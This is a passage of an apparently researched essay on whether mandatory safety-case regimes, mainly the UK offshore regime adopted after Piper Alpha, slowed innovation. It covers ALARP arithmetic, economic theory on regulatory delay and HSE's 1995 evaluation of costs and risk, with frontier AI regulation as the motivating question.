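# Did mandatory safety cases slow innovation? The record of the industries that adopted them

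## What a safety-case regime requires, and how slower innovation would show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system might be an oil platform, a nuclear plant, a warship or a medical pump. Under a safety-case regime, a company may not operate or sell the system until a regulator or some other gatekeeper has accepted its safety case. Britain has had such a regime for nuclear plants since 1959 and has added several others. Some people now want the same duty for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Others object that it would delay new products and favour the companies already in the market. The older industries have had this duty for decades, so their record is the obvious place to test that objection.

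### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

The regime for oil and gas installations in British waters followed the destruction of Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform. On 6 July 1988 a release of oil and gas there led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry and published his report on 12 November 1990. He made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately (Barrell 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). Barrell ran the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which took over offshore safety in April 1991.

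Before the reform, inspectors enforced one rigid set of rules on every installation (*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). Cullen's central recommendation shifted the work to operators, who would have to prepare a safety case for each installation and get the regulator to accept it. Onshore chemical plants already filed safety reports under rules from 1984, but those reports only had to supply information, and nobody formally accepted them. Barrell defended requiring acceptance offshore, arguing that a regulator could not consistently demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it.

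*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* turned the recommendation into law from 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit a safety case, and all 216 cases arrived on time, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case.

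### From hazard to acceptance

The law puts the work on the duty holder, the company legally responsible for the hazard. Offshore, that is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a drilling rig. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, which HSE issued to its assessors and the industry in 2006, sets out what the company has to show. To illustrate the steps, suppose that gas can leak from a compressor on a platform and that the valve meant to cut off the flow can stick.

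The company first looks for every hazard that could cause a major accident, including chains of events such as a leak followed by a stuck valve. It may use a standard checklist or a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if each flow or pressure departed from its design value. The company then estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it would kill. The 1992 regime required a quantitative risk assessment, which expresses these estimates in numbers, such as expected deaths a year. Since the regulations were revised in 2005, the company may choose a less numerical method if it explains why.

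The company then sets out its controls. HSE prefers measures that remove a hazard by design, then measures that prevent an accident, and then measures that detect it, contain it or protect people from it. For the compressor, the company might cut the number of joints that can leak, add gas detectors, fit a second shut-off valve and build a blast wall. It must also list further measures it could take, weigh each one, and explain which it will install and when.

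The argument ties these pieces together. For example, a company might argue that the risk of a compressor leak is acceptable because either of two independent valves will stop the flow and the workers' refuge can withstand a fire fed by the remaining gas. Each step needs evidence, such as test records for the valves and fire calculations for the refuge. An untested valve is not a reliable control, so the case must describe the management system, including who is in charge, how the company supervises contractors and how it audits itself. The company must also show how it consulted the workers' safety representatives.

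The company submits all this at least six months before a new production platform begins operations. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the regulator about 180 days to decide on a production installation, and about 90 days for a drilling rig or a significant change to an existing installation. A manager may send back a case in the first two weeks if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then read the parts in their own fields and raise issues in writing. The company answers these by about day 104 for a production installation, and the specialists return any answer that does not satisfy them. A senior official decides in the last five days, though the regulator and the company can agree to extend the timetable.

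In *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE tells its inspectors that they must use their own expert judgement in accepting a safety case, and that an accepted case does not guarantee a safe installation. The company must "demonstrate" that its arrangements are adequate, which HSE takes to mean "show", not "prove". Assessors decide on the basis of the document and the company's clarifications, and later inspections check whether the platform matches the document. Submitting a case late or incomplete is not an offence, but operating without an accepted one is, so the regime constrains companies most at start-up. A company could in principle build an unusual platform and only then learn that it may not operate it. To lower that risk, the 2005 regulations introduced an early design notification, which HSE comments on but does not accept or reject.

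The company must then keep the case up to date. The 1992 regulations required a new case every three years. The 2005 revision replaced these with a single case for the installation's whole life, with a thorough review every five years and a new submission for any significant change. This cut the number of submissions over a typical 25-year life from about 16 to 6, according to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 Post Implementation Review* (2020). The company may start building a major modification before HSE has accepted the revised case, but it may not operate the modified installation until HSE has done so.

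### Goal-setting rules and the ALARP test

Safety cases usually go with goal-setting regulation, which sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose how. Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment or procedure to be used. For example, a prescriptive rule might require a particular type of valve at a particular distance from the compressor, while a goal-setting rule might require only that a leak not feed a fire that reaches the refuge. The company explains in its safety case how it has met that goal.

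Regulators present this freedom as good for new technology. HSE argues that it lets companies apply new or existing technologies in whatever way makes them most productive. NOPSEMA's *At a glance*, from Australia's offshore regulator, adds that prescriptive rules quickly go out of date in a technically complex industry. Both bodies run goal-setting regimes, and they offer a rationale for the freedom without measuring how many new designs it produced.

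In Britain the goal is usually to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase's legal meaning goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. A company may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The presumption is therefore that the company will adopt the measure, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it as soon as costs exceeded benefits.

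The invented compressor shows the arithmetic. Say that the leak and the stuck valve together have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an explosion in any year, that the explosion would kill 20 people, and that the platform has 20 years left to run. A second valve would halve the chance, to 1 in 4,000. The money value of the benefit is:

cut in yearly chance × deaths per accident × years × value of preventing one death

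= 0.00025 × 20 × 20 × £1 million = £100,000

The £1 million is the figure that HSE used in its 2006 principles. The same document put the usual offshore multiplier for gross disproportion at six, and HSE treated six as the minimum. The company should therefore expect to fit the valve if it costs less than about £600,000, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject anything above £100,000. At £2 million it would have a respectable argument for refusing. But the answer depends heavily on the first number. If the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 500, the benefit rises to £400,000 and the threshold to £2.4 million, and the company has to buy the £2 million valve after all. (A full calculation would also discount future benefits, which lowers the figures somewhat.)

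HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, and it does not let a company base an ALARP decision on cost-benefit analysis alone. Its nuclear inspectors have started from a multiplier of up to three for risks to workers, and one of two to ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. Above a certain level of risk, the cost of a measure may no longer matter. The offshore industry has typically set that level at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for any individual worker.

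Companies usually don't calculate anything. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice where it exists, and a company that wants to do something else must show that its measures control the risk at least as well. HSE's offshore principles also suggest that a company may need a multiplier above six for very novel designs. A company can therefore use a new idea, but it must demonstrate more than a company that copies the last accepted platform.

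### Which industries have the duty

Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) compared six industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found that British safety-case law came soon after famous accidents. The nuclear regime followed the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The rail regime followed the King's Cross fire, the Clapham crash, and the break-up and sale of the national railway. The table sets out the regimes most relevant to innovation.

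| Industry | Since | Who accepts the case | What they accept | Force of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (UK) | 1959 | The nuclear regulator | A site and its plant | Statute, through a site licence |
| Offshore oil and gas (UK) | 1992 | HSE | Each installation | Statute; operating without acceptance is an offence |
| Rail (UK) | 1994 | For train operators, the company in charge of the track | An operator; new trains had a related acceptance process | Statute, with a company as gatekeeper |
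| Defence equipment (UK) | 1996 | Ministry of Defence | A ship, aircraft, vehicle or other product | Procurement standard |
| Infusion pumps (US) | 2014 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A model of pump | Guidance, within a wider system of pre-market approval |

Safety-case regimes differ in legal force. An oil company that starts operating before its safety case is accepted commits an offence. A defence contractor's customer, the Ministry of Defence, may refuse delivery, and the ministry is often the operator and regulator as well. On the railway, one company judged the safety cases of others that ran trains on its track. The FDA's document on infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, is guidance for manufacturers who already need the agency's agreement before selling a pump. A delay in one of these industries is therefore weak evidence of what requiring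 safety cases would do in another, particularly where whoever accepts the case has a commercial or military interest in the result.

### Four signs of slower innovation

"Innovation" is too vague to measure, so the claim that safety cases slow it needs to be made falsifiable. Slower innovation would, in principle, have four visible effects.

One sign of slower innovation is later entry into service, meaning that a product reaches its first user later than it would have without the regime. The length of the regulator's review is a poor measure of this. A 180-day review adds no delay if the platform takes two years to build and the company submits early. Delay arises when a finished product has to wait for acceptance, or when the regulator's questions force a redesign. Even then, the regime may not be the cause, since a train with faulty software would be late under any rules.

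If companies drop projects instead of finishing them late, there would be fewer new products, which a researcher would measure by counting new platforms, train types or pump models per year. But that count also depends on the oil price and government budgets. A researcher who relies on it would also be treating every missing product as a loss, including the dangerous ones that a safety regime is meant to stop.

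A safety case costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs a large one, because the work depends more on the hazard than on the size of the firm. The effect would show as fewer new firms entering the market each year, or as a shrinking market share for small companies.

The hardest effect to see is a shift towards familiar designs. Products might arrive on time, in the usual numbers and from the usual mix of companies, yet resemble one another more than before because companies have learned which designs regulators accept. The role of good practice under ALARP is a reason to expect this. A researcher could look for it by measuring the share of new products that reuse an already accepted design, or the time between a technology's first use abroad and its first use at home.

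Any of the four could also move the other way, because innovation might speed up if a safety-case regime replaces prescriptive rules that shut out new equipment.

### Why a comparison is hard to find

If the number of new platforms fell by a third in the years after 1993, we would learn little about the effect of safety cases without knowing what would have happened in the same industry without the regime. No industry ran an experiment that could show this. Sujan and colleagues found that companies and regulators adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better, not because anyone had measured the effect.

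The origin of these regimes makes their effect on innovation harder to isolate. Barrell remarked that it often takes a major accident to bring about a fundamental review of the rules, but a major accident also leads to many other changes. After Piper Alpha, operators installed another 57 subsea isolation systems, which cut off the flow of oil and gas through pipelines on the seabed, for more than £250 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. The Department of Energy brought in rules on emergency pipeline valves in 1989, and Cullen's other recommendations were going into effect over the same years as the safety cases.

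Managers at the time could not fully separate these influences either. In the survey behind HSE's 1995 evaluation, nine of 21 companies said that the safety-case regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence, but that report had proposed the regulations, so their answers don't clearly separate the two. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster had mattered most, and one described the regulations as a "happy coincidence" with changes already under way.

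Even the regime's start date is uncertain. A company could have started designing with a safety case in mind as soon as Cullen reported in November 1990, two and a half years before the regulations took effect and five years before an accepted case became compulsory for existing installations. A study that treats 1992 as the last year before the regime may therefore have a baseline that includes some of the regime's effects.

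These problems can make the regime look better for safety and worse for innovation than it was. Accidents would probably have fallen after 1988 anyway, because that year was exceptionally bad and the explosion had frightened everyone offshore, but in a simple before-and-after comparison the regime would appear to have caused the fall. The same fright may have made companies wary of untried designs, and that caution would also appear to be the regime's doing. On the railway, the safety-case regulations and privatisation arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

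Some partial substitutes exist. A researcher can compare British waters with another country's, though oil companies everywhere had heard about Piper Alpha. The 2005 revision is more promising in one respect, because it followed a review of the regime rather than a new disaster, and it changed the paperwork but not the basic duty. A researcher can also trace, week by week, what delayed a single product. Unlike industry totals, this can establish a cause, but it works only for products that somebody tried to build.

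## What economic theory predicts

A company develops a new product when it expects sales to more than repay the cost. A safety-case duty can raise or lower both sales and costs, so in theory it could slow innovation or increase it. Most of this theory concerns pre-market approval, meaning any requirement that an authority approve a product before it goes on sale, but much of it also applies to safety cases.

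### How the duty could slow innovation

A fixed compliance cost can concentrate a market even if the regulator treats every company alike, because a small company may have to pay about as much for a safety case as a large one. Suppose a safety case costs £6 million. A company that expects to sell 1,000 units has to recover £6,000 on each, while one that expects to sell 100 has to recover £60,000. If the large company sets a price that just covers its own costs, the small one can't match it without losing money, so it leaves the market or never enters. The remaining companies face less competition and may be able to charge more.

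Large companies can also reuse parts of an accepted case in the next one, and a single refusal is less likely to ruin them. A regulator knows more about a company whose products it has assessed before, so even without bias it may approve that company's next product sooner. *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation* (McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues, 2020), a review for the British government, cites studies of the drug industry in which safety regulation reduced innovation at smaller firms and concentrated it in multinationals. It also cites Katz (2007), who counters that a plainly good product is cheap to test, so the cost falls mainly on companies with poor ones. This argument seems weakest for unfamiliar designs, whose quality is rarely plain before testing.

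Delay costs the company income. If a rival product will take over the market on a fixed date, every month of delay loses a month's sales for good. An oil company loses less, because the oil is still in the ground when production starts. Prieger, in *The Timing of Product Innovation and Regulatory Delay*, modelled a regulated company that chooses when to introduce a product, and found that when development gets cheaper over time, an extra day of regulatory delay can postpone the introduction by more than a day. In simple terms, the expected delay makes the product worth less to the company, so it gives up less by waiting for development costs to fall.

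A company also has to decide whether to invest before it knows what the regulator will accept. Braeutigam's *The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation* lists three things a regulated innovator doesn't know in advance: whether and when the technology will work, whether and for how long the regulator will delay it, and how much the company will gain from it. McEntaggart and colleagues expect such uncertainty to harm innovation most where it needs large investments over many years, as with drugs, and less where it is cheap, as with software.

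The wording of the law can add to the doubt. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, warned that companies may be unable to predict how a regulator will read a word like "reasonable", and that the regulator may judge their decisions with hindsight. Some will play safe and spend far more than the risk warrants. Decker gave the duty to reduce risk "as far as reasonably practicable" as an example. (Under ALARP, some of this extra spending is deliberate.)

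Uncertainty should also affect which products companies try to build. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, argued that prior approval has little effect on clearly promising inventions, which companies pursue anyway, or on clearly harmful ones, which they soon drop. It mainly affects a "grey zone" in between, where companies abandon some inventions that would have benefited society. Larouche and Yu also expect prior approval to favour improvements to existing kinds of product over disruptive products, because lawmakers write the definitions and tests with existing products in mind. Aviation law, for example, catered for piloted commercial aircraft and hobbyists' models, and fitted drones badly.

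The regulator knows less about a new kind of design than the company that invented it, and starts learning about it later. The first company to apply therefore spends extra staff time and waits longer while it teaches the regulator how the technology works and what could go wrong. Once the regulator has accepted one such design, a second company can make much the same argument and expect a quicker answer. Each company then has a reason to let another go first, and if they all wait, the regulator never learns about the technology.

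### A worked example

A hypothetical product costs £90 million to develop and earns £2 million a month for 60 months, until a rival product replaces it. Its total income is £120 million, which leaves a profit of £30 million. If the company must also produce a safety case, that costs another £6 million, and waiting for acceptance delays the launch by seven months. The rival still arrives on the same date, so the company loses seven months of sales, worth £14 million. Its profit falls to £10 million.

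Now add a 10% chance that the regulator refuses the case after the company has spent all its money. A refusal would cost the company £96 million, so the expected result is:

0.9 × £10m − 0.1 × £96m = £9m − £9.6m = −£0.6m

A company that goes by the average outcome would drop the project.

| Situation | Expected income | Spending | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety-case duty | £120m | £90m | £30m |
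| With a £6m safety case | £120m | £96m | £24m |
| With a seven-month delay as well | £106m | £96m | £10m |
| With a 10% chance of refusal as well | £95.4m | £96m | −£0.6m |

The paperwork costs £6 million, the delay £14 million and the risk of refusal £10.6 million. A government that measured the burden by asking companies what they spend on safety cases would miss about four-fifths of it.

The result depends heavily on when a refusal comes. Suppose the company shows the regulator its design early, and would learn of a refusal after spending only £30 million in all. The expected gain is then 0.9 × £10m − 0.1 × £30m = £6m, so the company goes ahead, even though the paperwork, the delay and the chance of refusal are the same as before. Britain introduced early design notification offshore in 2005 for this reason.

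The cost of delay depends heavily on the rival. If the company started selling seven months later but could still sell for a full 60 months, it would lose about £3 million in interest at 5% a year, which is less than the cost of the paperwork.

### Trust and fewer disasters

Buyers who can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one won't pay extra for safety, so companies that spend money on it may be unable to recover the cost. Economists call this a market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. If buyers trust the regulator's acceptance of a product, they can pay more for the safe one, and the company has a better reason to develop it. Katz made this argument about American drug trials. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) argues that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, helped European makers of medical and industrial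 equipment win a reputation for quality.

The size of this benefit should depend on who is at risk. A hospital that buys an infusion pump cares a great deal whether the pump is safe. On an oil platform, workers bear much of the risk, and buyers get the same oil whether or not the platform is safe.

A disaster at one company can also stop its competitors' work, if the government suspends similar operations or the public turns against the whole industry. No company has a full incentive to prevent this, because part of the loss falls on its rivals. A safety-case duty could protect innovation by making such disasters rarer. In the invented example, the paperwork costs £6 million and a year-long halt would cost the company £24 million, so the duty would have to cut the chance of a halt during the product's life by 25 percentage points to break even. Year-long halts are probably too rare in most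 industries for that. But a permanent ban just before launch would cost £120 million, so cutting the chance of one by five percentage points would be enough.

### Whether goal-setting rules favour innovation

Supporters of safety cases more often point to the freedom that goal-setting rules give companies. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a prescriptive rule that requires a one-metre rail along a cliff edge. A company that moved the footpath well back from the edge would keep people from falling but break the rule.

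Penny and colleagues worked for Britain's aviation regulator and for Adelard, a firm that advises on safety cases. They argued that prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they may not suit a new technology and may even create dangers. Old rules may also stop companies from adopting best practice as it improves. They also argued that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make a new design safe. Decker reported modest support for this argument from regulators that had set goals and had seen some innovation in how companies complied.

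However, companies have to be able to use this freedom. Penny and colleagues noted that some contractors still struggled to write a reasonable argument or provide convincing evidence, even though the Ministry of Defence had used goal-based standards for several years. Safety experts were scarce, and companies often brought them in to justify a finished design. Penny and colleagues thought habits might take several years to change fully. They suggested, among other remedies, sharing accepted safety cases as models for newcomers. This would help later applicants but would also give each company another reason not to go first.

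They also wanted the regulator to demand stronger evidence for riskier software, and novelty was one of the factors that would raise the required level of evidence. They tried to write a procedure for setting that level but couldn't find one suitable for a regulation. An innovator would therefore know that it needed more evidence than a company with a familiar design, but not how much more.

Companies' freedom to choose how to meet a safety goal may also shrink over time. They ask for guidance because the goal alone gives them too little direction. Decker found that they may then treat the guidance as a set of rules, or that the regulator may accept only a few familiar solutions. Detailed rules let a company invest in an approved technology with confidence, and small companies may prefer to be told what to do.

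Not all of the resulting innovation is welcome. Decker cites New Zealand's "leaky buildings" episode as a warning. After the country adopted goal-based building rules, builders widely took up cheap new methods whose durability was poorly understood.

The argument also gives only limited support to safety cases in particular, because the freedom comes from setting goals, and a government could do that without requiring anyone to accept a safety case in advance. The benefit depends on what the regime replaces. British offshore companies were freed from rigid rules, but a company whose product was never subject to detailed rules gains no new freedom and still bears the costs.

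Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether evidence could decide between goal-setting and prescriptive standards. They traced the disagreement to two "worldviews", sets of assumptions and expectations that lead people to prefer one or the other. Goal-setting should bring its benefits if the assumptions behind it hold, but it has pitfalls if they don't. They reached no definitive conclusion about which worldview is right, but they indicated how one might identify relevant evidence.

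Several assumptions in Penny and colleagues' argument look testable. If prescriptive rules block better designs, there should be records of companies seeking exemptions and being refused. If companies use their new freedom, the designs that regulators accept should become more varied after the change. And if innovators understand their own hazards best, regulators' assessors should rarely find a serious hazard that the company missed.

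### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Broad reviews of regulation and innovation find no single effect. McEntaggart and colleagues combined a literature review with case studies of driverless cars, automated recruitment, home boilers and online health services. They concluded that knowing how a regulation affects companies, for example through costs or incentives, doesn't show whether innovation will rise or fall. Higher compliance costs can take money from a company's research or lead it to invent a cheaper way to comply.

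Environmental rules have the most favourable record. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, in *Regulation and Innovation*, a 2025 review for Britain's Innovation and Research Caucus, report that they have a moderate positive effect on green innovation. Meyers and de Streel wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a research group whose supporters include regulators and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They found reasonable support for the idea that tough environmental rules redirect innovation or prompt innovation that wouldn't otherwise have happened. It is more controversial whether such rules make companies more productive overall. The effects of rules on competition, prices and market entry vary from case to case.

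McEntaggart and colleagues found little research on worker safety and only a small literature on product safety, much of it old and most of it about food and drugs. The evidence is therefore weakest for platforms, trains and reactors, and the results from environmental policy may not transfer to them. Meyers and de Streel report that environmental studies often find an inverted U, with innovation rising and then falling as rules get stricter. Weak rules create paperwork without changing companies' plans, tougher rules lead companies to innovate, and very tough rules drive some of them out of the market. A government can measure carbon emissions and adjust the price of carbon until companies respond. It can't measure the chance of a rare explosion nearly as well, so it has little evidence for judging whether a safety-case duty is too weak or too strict.

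All three reviews report that compliance tends to be harder for small companies, though Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah add that a small company can avoid expensive mistakes by considering the rules early in development. How much this burden affects innovation depends on which companies innovate. In the case studies by McEntaggart and colleagues, it mattered less for boilers and driverless cars, where development is expensive and a few companies dominate, than for recruitment software and online health services, where start-ups produce many of the new ideas. One interviewee in the health business advised customers to leave out features that might legally make their product a medical device. These case studies rest largely on interviews, and companies have an interest in describing regulation as a burden.

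Regulation's effect on innovation may also change over time. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a study of biotechnology in which innovation fell after a new safety regulation and recovered a couple of years later, apparently because companies had learned to work with it. A researcher who looked only at the first year could have mistaken a temporary drop for a permanent one.

### Why the sign of the net effect remains open

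Theory can't settle whether a safety-case duty slows innovation on balance, partly because going without the duty has drawbacks too. Larouche and Yu point out that society has to sort harmful inventions from useful ones in any case, either by testing them before sale or through the injuries, lawsuits and withdrawals that follow. Prior approval shifts more of that burden to before sale. It lets in fewer dangerous products but also keeps out some good ones, and theory doesn't predict how often regulators will wrongly approve or reject a product.

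The balance also depends on how much acceptance raises sales, which differs between industries. In the invented example, a sales increase of less than 1% would make the project worth doing, but it would take an increase of about 32% to leave the company as well off as without the duty. A hospital might conceivably pay that much more for a pump it trusts. Nobody would pay 32% more for oil because it came from a platform with an accepted safety case, so the same regime could encourage new pumps and discourage new platforms.

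## What the official evaluation of the offshore regime found

The duty was therefore likely to be mainly a cost for a North Sea oil company. In 1995 HSE tried to measure that cost and the gain in safety in its interim evaluation of the 1992 regulations. It had planned to wait until late 1997 or 1998, when the regime would have been fully in force for about two years. The Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, was disappointed by the long wait, so HSE brought the main evaluation forward to late 1996 and carried out an interim one first.

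### The five studies

| Study | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' views | Aberdeen University | 78 interviews at 21 duty holders and four contractors |
| Cost of compliance | Aberdeen University | Spending figures from 19 of the same 21 duty holders |
| Workers' views | Aberdeen University | 1,102 questionnaires |
| Submission and assessment of cases | HSE | HSE's own records up to 31 March 1995 |
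| Effect on risk | HSE | Risk estimates in 13 safety cases |

HSE was evaluating its own rules, so it had a reason to conclude that they worked. To get franker answers, it paid Aberdeen University's research company to do three of the studies. The researchers chose which companies to study and gave HSE anonymised results. But HSE did the other two studies itself and wrote the overall conclusions.

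The 21 duty holders were 16 oil and gas operators and five drilling rig owners, of various sizes and nationalities. The researchers interviewed their managers between February and April 1995, when HSE had accepted fewer than half of the safety cases it had received. Many managers were therefore commenting on a regulator that had not yet decided whether to accept the safety cases for their own installations.

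None of the five studies measured innovation. The interviewers mainly asked how companies managed and audited safety, how they prepared their cases, and what they learned from one another. Whether a company had delayed, redesigned or dropped a project was not one of the main questions. The sample consisted of companies already operating in British waters, so it could not have included any that had stayed away because of the regulations.

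### What compliance cost

The researchers asked each company what it had spent on safety beyond its normal operations. They tried to separate the cost of the safety-case regulations from the cost of other rules, such as the requirement for emergency pipeline valves, and of voluntary changes companies had made after Piper Alpha. Many companies said this was very hard. The researchers then scaled up the results to cover companies outside the sample.

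The researchers estimated that the industry had spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion between 1988 and the end of 1995, at 1995 prices. They attributed £1,189 million to £1,355 million of this to the safety-case regulations. The true figure is probably a little higher, because only six oil companies had counted their senior managers' time. The researchers thought this left out about £100 million, and HSE suggested attributing half of that to the regulations.

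HSE's economists had put the cost over the same period at £1,228 million to £2,048 million, so the estimate was near the bottom of their range. This is a limited test of their forecasting, because they derived the range from a cost-benefit analysis that HSE had revised in September 1994, when companies had already submitted their cases and spent much of the money.

HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1995, according to Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996). The cost works out to about £5 million to £6 million per installation, but the breakdown from the 19 companies shows that most of the money paid for equipment.

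| What the 19 companies spent, 1992–1995 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases for existing installations | 102 | 11% |
| Safety cases for new installations | 26 | 3% |
| Safety cases for changes and abandonments | 6 | 1% |
| Equipment and building work | 780 | 80% |
| Management systems, safety staff and training | 57 | 6% |
| Total | 971 | |

The largest named items were refuges to shelter workers from fire (£202 million) and moving or separating living quarters (£121 million). If other companies divided their spending the same way, the documents cost roughly £700,000 to £800,000 per installation.

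The average also combines rigs and platforms, which had very different costs. The researchers estimated that drilling companies had spent £56 million to £134 million on all safety measures since Piper Alpha. They assumed that these companies had about 85 safety cases, which works out at £0.7 million to £1.6 million per safety case. Oil and gas companies had spent an estimated £2,259 million to £2,504 million, or about £16 million to £18 million for each of the other 140 or so installations.

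These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of a new design. The £26 million covers only the documents, and a company that built a larger refuge into a new platform from the start may not have recorded the extra cost separately. Companies seem to have spent most of the money on bringing old platforms up to standard. That spending could still have slowed innovation if it came from budgets for new projects, but the researchers didn't trace its source.

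The companies reported less than £20 million in financial benefits between 1988 and 1995. HSE had expected the benefits to start small and reach £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, against costs of £1.55 billion to £2.4 billion. The interim evaluation could therefore check the early costs but not most of the benefits expected to justify them. Every company also reported considerable benefits it couldn't put a figure on, such as fewer accidents and less lost production, but only a minority of managers thought that changes in safety management had made operations more efficient.

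The estimate also leaves out HSE's charges for the time it spent assessing safety cases, which companies didn't yet have to pay. These charges began in October 1999, as Process Engineering reported in *HSE set to charge oil and offshore industry for safety work* (2000).

### Predicted deaths on 13 installations

HSE's study of risk used the companies' own estimates of each worker's chance of being killed in a year, before and after planned improvements. Multiplying that chance by the number of workers gives the expected number of deaths a year. For example, one steel platform that started up in 1978 had 155 people on board, which HSE doubled to 310 to include workers on leave. The company put each worker's chance of death at 3.9 in 1,000 before the improvements and 0.83 in 1,000 after, so expected deaths fell from about 1.2 a year to 0.26.

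Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms, including the one in the example, accounted for 82% of the fall. All three started above the 1 in 1,000 level that the industry usually treats as the limit, and the planned work would bring them below it. Expected deaths on the other ten installations combined fell by only about 0.5 a year.

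One of those ten platforms started up in 1993, so its designers were probably working while the safety-case regulations were being developed. Its predicted risk still fell by 60%. A recent design could evidently leave much room for improvement, although one platform is too few to say how often this happened.

The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. Scaling up their results to the whole industry would imply 50 expected deaths a year before the improvements and about 35 lives saved a year after them. The accident record doesn't support this. Official figures in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1999) show between 1 and 13 deaths a year in British oil and gas extraction from 1986–87 to 1997–98, excluding Piper Alpha. Adding the 167 men who died there brings the average to only about 19 a year.

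Either the 13 installations were unusually dangerous, or the companies' calculations overstated the risk, or both. HSE used the installations whose safety cases gave enough numbers for a comparison, and companies planning large improvements may have been more likely to supply those numbers.

The "after" figures were also predictions about work that companies hadn't finished. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. They would if a company overstated both risks by the same proportion, but not if it overestimated how much a new refuge would help. Companies also had a reason to be optimistic, since they were using these numbers to get their safety cases accepted.

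HSE attributed the fall only partly to the regulations. The three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons, and some of the reduction came from reorganising how they processed oil and gas. Other new rules and companies' own responses to Piper Alpha also contributed. HSE concluded only that there was "potential" for a reduction of about 70%. A year later Baily, an HSE inspector, wrote without either qualification that the safety-case regime had reduced average individual risk by about 70%. He also reported that companies were reconsidering some of their promised improvements and looking for other ways to achieve the same results, so the improvements they finally made may have differed from those assumed in the calculations.

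### What managers and workers said

Most managers supported the regulations. They said formal risk assessment had drawn attention to the most serious risks and helped them spend money where it mattered. Some companies had found dangers they hadn't known about, and others costly procedures they could drop. Of the 16 oil and gas operators, 15 said the regulations had also benefited their operations overseas. Some of the largest saw their experience with safety cases as a competitive advantage in other countries, but no smaller company did.

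Irritation with the paperwork was widespread. Managers called the process too bureaucratic and inflexible, and said it created extra work for supervisors offshore as well as for head office. Many companies lacked the expertise to do the quantitative risk assessment and had to hire consultants. Some managers doubted the resulting estimates of total deaths, particularly when the numbers conflicted with their own experience.

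Managers also feared a return to prescriptive rules. Most who said so were thinking of new regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response, and the official code of practice that came with them. Decker warns of much the same problem, that companies may come to treat guidance as rules. But in early 1995 this was a fear about the future, and the researchers recorded no design that the new rules had blocked.

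The rig owners' more basic objection was that the government had written the regulations in response to the disaster on Piper Alpha, a production platform, and many of a production platform's hazards don't exist on a drilling rig. One company complained that it had to write a separate safety case for every rig, even though some were identical. Only one of the five rig owners was negative about the regulations as a whole. Contractors complained that oil companies were giving them more responsibility for design and operation, and that the regulations didn't take this into account.

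Managers said that the bureaucracy was a particular problem for smaller companies, but the survey can't show how large the problem was. Three smaller companies did not take part because their managers were too busy. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence on such companies was incomplete and suggested examining them especially closely in later studies. If the most strained companies were the least able to spare time for an interview, the survey would understate the burden on smaller companies.

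The workers' survey was larger. The researchers handed out questionnaires at ten heliports and on flights between Aberdeen and Shetland. Of those who replied, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case for every installation made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. Fewer than 1% felt less confident. But almost a quarter thought that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought that HSE was responsible for producing them. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that safety cases had made anyone safer.

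Workers' accounts of their own installations are more useful. Among those who had been on the same installation for at least a year, 53% had noticed changes in how it was run since the start of 1993. About 70% of the changes workers listed made them feel safer. Many of the changes that made them feel less safe involved staff cuts, which the researchers could not attribute directly to the regulations.

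### How HSE used its power to refuse

By 31 March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases for existing installations. It had planned to complete 118 assessments by then but had completed 92. It then accepted another 136 cases in eight months to meet the November deadline.

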